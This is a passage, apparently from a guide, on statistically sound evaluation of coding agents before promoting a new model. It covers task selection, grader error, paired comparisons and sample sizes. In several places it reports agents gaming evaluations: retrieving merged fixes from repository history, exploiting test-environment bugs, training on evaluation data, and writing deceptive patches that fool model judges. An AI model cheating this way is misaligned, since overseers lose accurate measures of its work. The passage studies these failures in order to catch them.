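The overall 70% describes the firm's usual mix, but the result for small features is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70%. The firm could sample more feature tasks to narrow that interval, but it would then have to weight each class by its real share of the work, or the extra features would lower the overall rate. Within each class, the firm should also label tasks by risk, such as whether they touch payments or customer data, so that it can spot failures that would do the most harm even when the average is good.

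These 200 tasks do not cover the firm's second request, to merge documentation corrections without review. Jha and colleagues exclude documentation-only changes because no test can check them. The firm needs a separate set of documentation tasks and a different kind of grader.

Some tasks must stay unseen while the team adjusts its harness. If engineers try twenty prompts on the same tasks and keep the best, they have fitted the harness to those tasks, even though the model has not changed. Jarmak advises setting the unseen tasks aside before any tuning, opening them only at a decision point agreed in advance, and recording every opening. Engineers who see even a list of the kinds of task that failed can use it to guide later tuning. The firm might collect 260 tasks, use 60 to adjust prompts and save the other 200 for the decision.

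The set also goes out of date as the code changes, as models improve and as more people see the tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend drawing new tasks periodically. Each time, the firm has to run the incumbent again on the new set, because its earlier score came from different tasks. The firm should not drop tasks merely because every model passes them. When Liu and colleagues removed the tasks that could not distinguish any of the top twenty systems, the gaps between scores looked twice as wide, but the results still could not separate any system from the one ranked next to it. Dropping easy tasks would also make the set harder than the firm's real work.

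### Databricks' benchmark

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, followed much of this procedure in 2026. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe choosing recent pull requests that were written by people, had good tests and changed only a few modules. The tasks covered server code, the web interface and configuration, in several languages. The team rewrote each description to remove the solution and checked every task by hand. Where a test required an exact string, for instance, they rewrote it to check behaviour instead.

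Each agent worked until it declared the task finished. The team then added the hidden tests to the agent's code and ran them. They did not use a model to judge the results, because in their experience a model judge rewards answers that sound right.

Some early scores looked too good, so the team read the records of those runs. They found that the merged solution was still in the repository's history, where an agent could retrieve it. They then cut the working copy off from the repository during each run. A team that looked only at final scores could have promoted a model for retrieving the existing solution rather than writing its own.

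With the leak closed, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the tasks at an average of $1.94 each. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 81% at $2.09 each. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token, but Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens. GLM 5.2, an open model, was "statistically tied" with Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task. When the team ran the same models in different harnesses, quality stayed the same but cost sometimes more than doubled. A simple harness called Pi was often cheaper because it sent the model about a third as much text at each turn.

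The cost differences between harnesses are fairly convincing, because they are large and the team identified the cause. The quality comparisons are harder to assess, because Gaba and colleagues give neither the number of tasks nor confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues calculate that, with 100 tasks for each model, a test can reliably detect a difference of about 17 points. Running both models on the same tasks can make smaller differences detectable, but the 6-point difference between Opus and Sonnet could still be due to chance.

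Databricks also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its article concludes that firms need a mix of models and harnesses, and promotes the company's own products for switching between them. That does not make the results wrong, and the company had good reason to want accurate ones for its own engineers. But another firm should borrow the method rather than the ranking, because even a perfect study of Databricks' code would not establish which model suits a firm with different languages, tests and habits.

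### What past tickets leave out

Merged work with good tests is the easiest to turn into tasks, but it is tidier than engineers' everyday requests. SWE-bench Verified excluded unclear issues, and Databricks rewrote its descriptions until they were well specified. Meta kept its developers' own wording but used only conversations with a single request. An agent can't gain anything by asking a good question in any of these tests. The example firm could keep some tickets in their original vague form and have an engineer answer the agent's questions from a prepared sheet, so that both models get the same help.

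Very long tasks are missing too, and agents do much worse on them. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports a test on 43 requests from companies' established codebases, each set out in a product requirements document, the kind of specification a product manager writes for a whole feature. The test checks the results against 750 points, which experts audited. The best of 11 combinations of model and harness fully completed six of the 43 requests (14.0%). The firm could infer very little about work of this size from its 70% on ordinary tickets.

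Past tickets are least informative about work that nobody yet gives to an agent. Engineers delegate what they think the incumbent can handle, so a record of agent sessions leaves out the harder jobs where a better model might show an advantage. Jarmak adds that abandoned work and emergency repairs may leave no merged change to copy. Once engineers trust the new model after promotion, they will give it harder tasks, so its pass rate may fall even though the model is no worse. The firm can write a few such tasks by hand, but it should report them separately from the 200 because it cannot know how common they will become until engineers start using the new model.

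## Deciding what counts as a success

Each of the firm's 200 tasks ends with a patch that a grader must accept or reject. For the first request, a success is a patch that does what the ticket asked and that the firm's engineers would merge. Tests, human reviewers and model judges (language models that grade another model's work) can all accept a bad patch or reject a good one.

### Tests, reviewers and model judges

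Tests are cheap to run and usually give the same result every time, but they check only the cases somebody thought to include. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They aimed new tests at code the old ones had missed, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. Some of the new tests may be too strict, like the faulty ones OpenAI found in the original benchmark, but they are unlikely to account for a drop of that size.

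A patch can also behave correctly and still be badly written. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asks for every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

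A human reviewer can spot that problem but may not check whether a change does what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) merged. Nine of them produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Many came with tests, which can reassure a reviewer, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they were not evidence that the fix worked. The firm can catch this automatically by running the agent's new tests on the old code and checking that at least one fails. Reviewers can miss security problems too. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged some changes that a security scanner had flagged, with no visible discussion of the warning.

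Reviewers also reject sound work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 agent-written fixes and found timing and workflow among the reasons for not merging, along with failed tests and incomplete fixes. Past merge decisions are therefore a poor substitute for a new review against a stated standard.

A model judge costs less than an engineer and can assess things that tests can't, such as whether a name is clear, but its verdicts are less dependable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models to judge, without running tests, whether short programs met their requirements. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this much worse. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that model judges can be accurate on code, especially repairs, but that their scores shift greatly with cues in the prompt unrelated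 to the code's quality. An agent's confident summary of its own work could be such a cue, so the firm should withhold the summary from the judge.

Patches written to deceive are even harder to judge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model judge identified deceptive security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%. It also cites evidence that judges that run code and judges that only read it catch different mistakes, and work best together. The firm could grade patches with tests first, then have engineers review them, using a model judge to flag places that need a closer look.

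### METR's maintainer study

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They either accepted each one or requested changes and gave the main reason.

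The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what wrote each patch, although they may have recognised some of the old ones or guessed from the style. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, but rated about 85% of all 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

To adjust for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 2.7 points. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

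Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches from it that did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

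The tests rejected few good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, so the true rate of wrong rejections could be higher.

METR cautions that each model had one attempt and could not revise its patch after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers were reviewing old problems and could not run the projects' automated checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. One person did all the pytest reviews, so nobody can tell whether the larger gap comes from the project's standards or from that reviewer's.

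The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were already in use when the study appeared. METR found some evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The study gives teams good reason to check whether passing patches are mergeable, but they should not assume that half of a 2026 model's passing patches are unfit.

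Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blinded review with 2026 models. The closest work is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and decided what would stop them from merging a solution. Tests, automatic checks and a model judge apply those criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100.

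Those scores are already out of date. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in version 1.1 of the benchmark. Part of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark. The scores do not separate failed tests from poor quality, and maintainers did not review each patch blind to its source, so the scores do not show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

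Cognition's procedure is still worth copying. Before a task goes into use, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to pass. If it passes, the author tightens the grading criteria.

### When the wrong model comes first

Grader errors matter most when two models have similar scores. Suppose one model passes 80% of tasks and half of its passing patches are mergeable, so it produces a mergeable patch for 40% of tasks. Another model passes 78%, and 60% of its passing patches are mergeable, which gives 46.8%. The second model scores 2 points lower on the tests but is 6.8 points better at producing mergeable patches, which is what the firm wants.

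Amazon's coding agent ranked first on SWE-bench Verified with 55%, and an agent called devlo ranked second with 54.2%. *UTBoost* (2025) ran more tests and found seven wrong patches among Amazon's passes and three among devlo's. Subtracting those leaves the two agents tied at 268 correct patches out of 500. Across the whole ranking, corrections of this kind changed the position of 24.4% of the entries.

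Errors do not always change the order. Let *m* be the share of a model's patches that are really mergeable. Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of the mergeable patches and a share *b* of the others. The measured pass rate *p* is then:

p = a × m + b × (1 − m)

If a grader accepts good patches at rate *a* and bad patches at rate *b*, and these rates are the same for two models, the difference between the models' measured pass rates is (*a* − *b*) times the true difference. As long as *a* is greater than *b*, the better model still comes first on average, though by a smaller margin. The order can reverse when the grader is more lenient with one model than the other. METR's findings suggest this is a real risk for code, because the models differed in how often their passing patches had problems that tests don't detect.

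In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, using a third model to judge their responses. The model that was actually 4.8 points better appeared to be 12.7 points worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 7.9 to 17.3 points worse, so the wrong result looked well supported. The size of the error may not carry over to code, because these were exam questions and the judge was very poor at assessing one of the models.

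### Correcting a cheap grader

A team can estimate *a* and *b* by having engineers review a sample of patches that the cheap grader has also marked. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the true rate:

m = (p − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for medical screening tests. Suppose engineers review 100 patches from earlier trials and judge 50 of them mergeable. The tests had accepted 45 of the mergeable patches and 25 of the other 50, so *a* is 90% and *b* is 50%. If the candidate passed 140 of its 200 tasks, or 70%, its corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 50%.

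The corrected figure is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the confidence interval that allows for luck in both the tasks and the reviewed sample, and here the interval runs from about 23% to 76%. It is this wide because the correction divides by a − b, which magnifies every error in the estimates, and with tests this lenient a − b is only 0.4. If the engineers had instead done the same amount of reviewing on 100 of the candidate's own patches, chosen at random, and found 50 mergeable, they wouldn't have needed the tests at all and the interval would have been about 40% to 60%.

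Correction is more useful when the cheap grader is accurate and has marked thousands of attempts. To reduce the amount of reviewing, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad examples, then drawing more of the remaining sample from whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

Estimating *a* and *b* once and reusing them for every model can make the error worse. In Fiedler's biology test, it made the better model appear 33 points behind instead of 12.7. He got better results from PPI++, which uses a separate human-reviewed sample for each model. The method starts with the share of the sample that people accepted. If the cheap grader's pass rate is higher on the sample than on all the attempts, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the method lowers the estimate. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse. PPI++ put the better biology model ahead, but it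 overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

The example firm should draw 100 of its 200 tasks at random and have engineers review both models' patches for them, including patches that failed the tests. At 12 minutes per review, this takes 20 hours of engineers' time per model, which is modest for a decision that affects every engineer. The firm can then use the test results on all 200 tasks to refine the estimate.

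### Checking the reviewers

The engineers' verdicts contain errors too, and the firm can measure them as METR did, by mixing known-good patches into the review and hiding where every patch came from. A merged patch can still be bad, as the performance fixes show, so the firm should choose changes that have worked in live use for several months. It should give them to engineers who did not originally write or review them. If two engineers independently review some of the same patches, the firm can also see how much a verdict depends on the reviewer.

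A small set of known-good patches gives only a rough correction. METR's 68% comes from 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%. METR's standard error of 2.7 points leaves out this uncertainty.

Reviewers also need to judge known-bad patches, such as old changes the firm later had to revert, so that the firm can estimate *b*, the share of bad patches they accept. Dividing by 68% sets *a* to 68% and *b* to zero in the equation above, which assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's patches overall, as in METR's illustration, but would accept 10% of bad ones. The corrected rate is then (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41% instead of 50%.

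Known-bad examples matter even more for the firm's second request, because engineers have to grade the documentation corrections by checking the text against the software instead of running tests. The firm can plant corrections that contain a dangerous mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. If the graders miss a third of the planted mistakes, a clean set of results is much weaker evidence that the candidate is safe.

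### Attempts that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Sometimes an agent passes a task in a way the task did not allow. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

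| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise.

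The choice can also decide which model a firm promotes. Suppose 12 of the candidate's 140 passes and two of the incumbent's 132 turn out to be cheating (invented figures):

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Candidate | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 140 of 200 (70.0%) | 132 of 200 (66.0%) |
| Discard | 128 of 188 (68.1%) | 130 of 198 (65.7%) |
| Count as failures | 128 of 200 (64.0%) | 130 of 200 (65.0%) |

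Someone who already prefers the candidate could defend either of the first two rules after seeing this table, so the firm has to write its rule into the promotion claim before testing. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, because the firm wants to know how often the agent does the work it was given. An attempt that also went outside the agent's permissions may be a serious failure, which under the firm's claim means automatic refusal.

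This rule can understate a model's ability. Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. Counting all of those as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor blocked the sources of the answers and reran the test, the model scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks without the existing fix.

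The best remedy is therefore to close the loophole and rerun both models on every task. Rerunning only the suspicious attempts would give more second chances to the model that cheated more often. The firm also needs to define cheating precisely, because looking things up online is often a normal part of programming. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the benchmark permits ordinary internet use but gives zero to a run that consults a source containing the solution. The agent's instructions should state the same rule, since METR found that the wording of instructions may affect how often a model cheats. Reviewers should examine both models' records with equal care and without knowing which model produced them, because a model inspected more closely will appear to cheat more.

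## Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

Suppose the firm closes the loopholes that allowed cheating and runs both models again on all 200 tasks. The incumbent now passes 140 and the candidate 148, so the candidate leads by 4 percentage points. (These figures and all the firm's results below are invented.) But the incumbent passed only 132 tasks the first time, and the model hasn't changed since. If one model can gain eight tasks between runs, an eight-task gap between two models may be very little evidence that one is better.

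### The same model, run twice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a coding agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its next token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In these 60,000 runs, mentioned earlier, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

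Scores varied even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token and so repeat itself exactly. Small rounding differences in the computers that run the model can change which token it chooses. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. On one Django task, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and broke the file, while the second fixed the bug.

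Lowering the temperature can also change the ability the team wants to measure. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. The firm should test both models at the settings its engineers will use.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and about 36 runs of each for the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference. These figures assume that scores on the 500 tasks have a standard deviation (a typical distance from their average) of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment. On 200 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 2.4 points, and two runs of one unchanged model would differ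 by at least 4 points nearly a quarter of the time.

The models in that experiment were weaker than a 2026 candidate, so the firm should measure its own variation. It can run the incumbent twice and analyse the two runs as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this check in its method and calls it a null test. If the analysis often finds a "significant" difference between the two runs, the analysis is flawed.

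Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (September 2026) studied variation on a single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Each of the six pairings of three harnesses and two models did the task 52 times.

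The standard deviation across identical runs was 0.0107 for the median pairing, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. When the researchers compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they saw between harnesses would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. Replacing one of the models with a larger one from the same family gave a clear average gain, yet the smaller model still came out ahead in 28% of single-run comparisons.

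Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. After the researchers rejected such runs, choosing the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program. A few attempts can therefore be enough to get a good result when results are easy to score, but still be far too few to rank two models. The study covers only one task, so the number of runs it recommends may not apply to other tasks.

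### Counting the disagreements

In a paired comparison, the firm runs both models on the same tasks and counts the tasks on which they differ.

| Invented results on 200 tasks | Incumbent passes | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate passes** | 118 | 30 |
| **Candidate fails** | 22 | 30 |

The models differ on 52 tasks, of which the candidate wins 30 and the incumbent 22. The 118 tasks that both pass and the 30 that both fail do not favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the 52 results would be like a fair coin toss. Fifty-two tosses give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 22 about a third of the time, so the candidate's lead could easily be luck. This calculation is McNemar's test (1947). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies it to rankings of language models.

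A confidence interval for the difference is more useful to the firm. Let b be the number of tasks that only the candidate wins, c the number that only the incumbent wins, and n the total. The difference in pass rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 30, c = 22 and n = 200, the difference is 4 points and the standard error is 3.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the candidate could be anywhere from about 3 points worse than the incumbent to about 11 points better.

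If the firm had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would have run from about −5 to +13. Pairing the scores by task narrows it because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, since the firm has to run both models anyway. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models on the same items, can do the arithmetic.

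### Better, or not much worse

The firm can claim superiority, meaning that the candidate is better, only if the whole interval lies above zero. This interval includes zero, so the firm has not shown superiority. Non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie above −5 points, the firm's margin. The interval's lower end is −3, so the candidate meets the pass-rate threshold in the first claim. A candidate that was really 5 points worse would pass this test about 2.5% of the time.

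If switching would bring a firm no other benefit, such as a lower price, the firm could instead require the candidate to be superior to the incumbent, as long as it states this in its promotion claim.

Some teams instead conclude that the models are equal when they find no significant difference, which is an easy mistake to make with a small test. Suppose another team tries 20 tasks, on which the incumbent passes 14 and the candidate 13, with two tasks passed only by the candidate and three only by the incumbent. The difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −27 to +17 points, so the candidate could be much worse. If the team treated every such result as a tie, it could get almost any model promoted by testing it on very few tasks. In a non-inferiority test, by contrast, using fewer tasks widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass.

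The size of the margin matters just as much. With 200 tasks and similar disagreement between the models, a candidate that was 5 points worse would pass a test with a 15-point margin about 80% of the time. After four such promotions, each measured against the latest incumbent, the firm's pass rate would have fallen from 70% to 50%. Even with a 5-point margin, five promotions that each lose 3 points would lower the pass rate from 70% to 55%, although each candidate would need a fairly large test to pass.

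The SWE-bench Verified ranking shows how small steps can hide a large drop. No two neighbours in its top thirty differ significantly, but Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of the 435 possible pairs, 41 of which remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A team that moved down the ranking one place at a time would never see a significant loss, yet it would finish 8.8 points lower. The firm can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with the best model it has ever promoted, while the provider still offers that model. It could also set a minimum pass rate for promotion.

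Lenient grading weakens a non-inferiority test too. The grader in the earlier example accepts 90% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, so a real loss of 10 points would appear as a loss of only 4. To keep the real margin at 5 points, the firm would have to use a margin of 2 points on the measured scores, and its result of −3 would fail.

### How many tasks the firm needs

The firm can calculate in advance how many tasks it needs to detect a given difference. Kotawala gives the standard formula for paired data:

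n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the firm wants to detect. The value of z₁ depends on the confidence the firm requires and is 1.96 for 95%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80%. The remaining term, σ², measures how much the models disagree. For pass/fail tasks, it equals the share of tasks on which one model passes and the other fails, minus δ².

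The firm's models differed on 52 of 200 tasks, or 26%. For a true gain of 4 points, σ² is 0.26 − 0.0016 = 0.2584. By the formula, the firm would need 7.85 × 0.2584 / 0.0016, or about 1,270 tasks, to detect that gain with 80% power. With 200 tasks, it would detect a true 4-point gain about one time in five. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is about 10 points.

The comparison needs fewer tasks when the two models' results differ less often. If they differed on 10% of the tasks instead of 26%, about 480 tasks would be enough. The size of the gain matters even more, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

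Showing non-inferiority usually takes fewer tasks than detecting a small gain, but it still takes more than the firm's 200. A test that small protects well against promoting a worse model, but if the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two differ on 26% of tasks, the candidate would pass only 28% of the time. To pass, it would have to score about 2 points higher than the incumbent by luck. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 820 tasks.

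Preparing the tasks is the main burden of a larger test. At the $1.94 per task that Databricks paid for Claude Opus 4.8, running two models on 1,270 tasks each would cost about $4,900. Engineers would also have to write and check over a thousand more tasks, and the firm may not have that many suitable pull requests. It might reasonably decide that a 4-point gain isn't worth the effort to confirm.

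Sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer for a paired test. Kotawala considers two models with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A paired test of these models needs 1,028 tasks. Three common tools, designed for separate samples, give 736 per model. A user who then applies the textbook correction for pairing, multiplying by 1 − 0.30, gets 515, about half the correct number. The formula above avoids this error because it uses the disagreements between the models directly.

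All these numbers also hold only if the firm analyses the results once, after the last task, because checking them repeatedly earlier raises the chance of a false promotion.

### More runs or more tasks

A firm that cannot find 1,270 tasks might run its existing ones several times. This removes only part of the uncertainty. Repeated runs average out the luck in how a model does on a given task, but not the luck in which tasks the firm happened to choose. Miller separates the two in the sample-size formula:

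n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of times each model attempts each task. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's result varies between attempts at the same task, so their contribution shrinks as K grows. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task, so repeating the same tasks does not reduce it.

Suppose σ_A² and σ_B² are both 0.10 for the firm's models, which leaves 0.0584 for ω². The table gives the number of tasks needed to detect a 4-point gain with 80% power.

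| Runs per task (invented variances) | Tasks needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| 2 | 780 | 1,560 |
| 4 | 530 | 2,120 |
| Unlimited | 290 | Unlimited |

Using an attempt on a new task is better than repeating an old one, because a new task reduces the effect of both kinds of luck. Repeats make sense when tasks are scarce and attempts are cheap. But with only 200 tasks, the firm cannot reach 80% power to detect a 4-point gain, no matter how many times it runs them. In Miller's similar example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

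The recommended 9 or 36 runs all use the same 500 tasks, so they can show which agent is better on those tasks but not which would be better on new ones. A firm that wants to know which agent will do better on next month's tickets needs the wider interval, which allows for chance variation both between runs and in the choice of tasks.

When the firm repeats tasks, it should average each model's results on each task, then compare those averages. It must not treat 200 tasks with five runs each as 1,000 separate tasks, because five attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

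### Tasks that share a repository

Tasks from one repository share a build system, libraries and coding conventions, so a model that uses the build system incorrectly may fail all of them for the same reason. If twenty tasks fail this way, the result is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the average number of tasks in each group. The correlation r is zero if the difference between the models varies as much within a group as across the whole set, and one if it is the same for every task in a group. Suppose the firm drew 20 tasks from each of ten repositories and r is 0.05. The multiplier is 1.95, so the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 103 independent ones. The same results now give an interval of −6 to +14 points instead of −3 to +11, so the candidate no longer meets the 5-point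 margin.

Even a weak correlation within groups can matter when the groups are large. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and grouped its questions into 14 subjects. For one pair, accounting for these groups raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple a score's standard error.

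The right correction depends on which repositories the claim covers. If the ten repositories are a sample from the firm's eighty, the firm needs to allow for chance in which ten it chose, and adding repositories will help more than adding tasks from the same ones. If they are the only repositories the firm has, and it weights each by its share of the work, it doesn't need to allow for chance in the choice of repositories. Tasks can still fall into smaller groups, such as five tickets from the same unfinished feature, so the firm should record each task's repository and feature when it builds the set.

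### Succeeding every time

Average pass rates also don't show how reliable a model is on a particular task. For example, two models might each pass 90% of attempts. One has a 90% chance of passing each task, while the other always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Engineers can learn which tasks not to give the second model, but the first may fail on any task.

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task. Pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, for the first model and still 90% for the second. A less demanding measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is relevant only when someone can tell which attempt worked.

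To estimate pass^k, the firm runs each task at least k times and counts the successes. The estimate for a task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With 9 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. The firm then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures for two of their combinations:

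| Model and harness | Average pass rate | At least one of five attempts | All five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five runs. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every task, that figure would be only about 10%, so its successes are concentrated on tasks that it nearly always solves. It solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once, so the result depended on the run for about a quarter of the benchmark.

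If an engineer will review every change, the agent can try again after an occasional failure, so the average pass rate is a reasonable guide. For a job that the agent repeats without supervision, such as updating the same documentation every night, pass^k is closer to what the firm needs to know. It measures the probability that all k attempts succeed. Neither measure can rule out a failure that occurs once in several thousand attempts.

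In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined consistency and other kinds of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

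| Kind of reliability | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times and compared results, actions and cost | Results varied between runs for all models |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but on GAIA it did not become better at separating successes from failures |
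| Safety | Used a model judge to look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in which one they try.

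Their consistency measure gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The measure depends on accuracy more than the researchers intend, since a model that passes 95% of all attempts cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are spread. A firm that cares about success rather than consistency alone should use pass^k instead.

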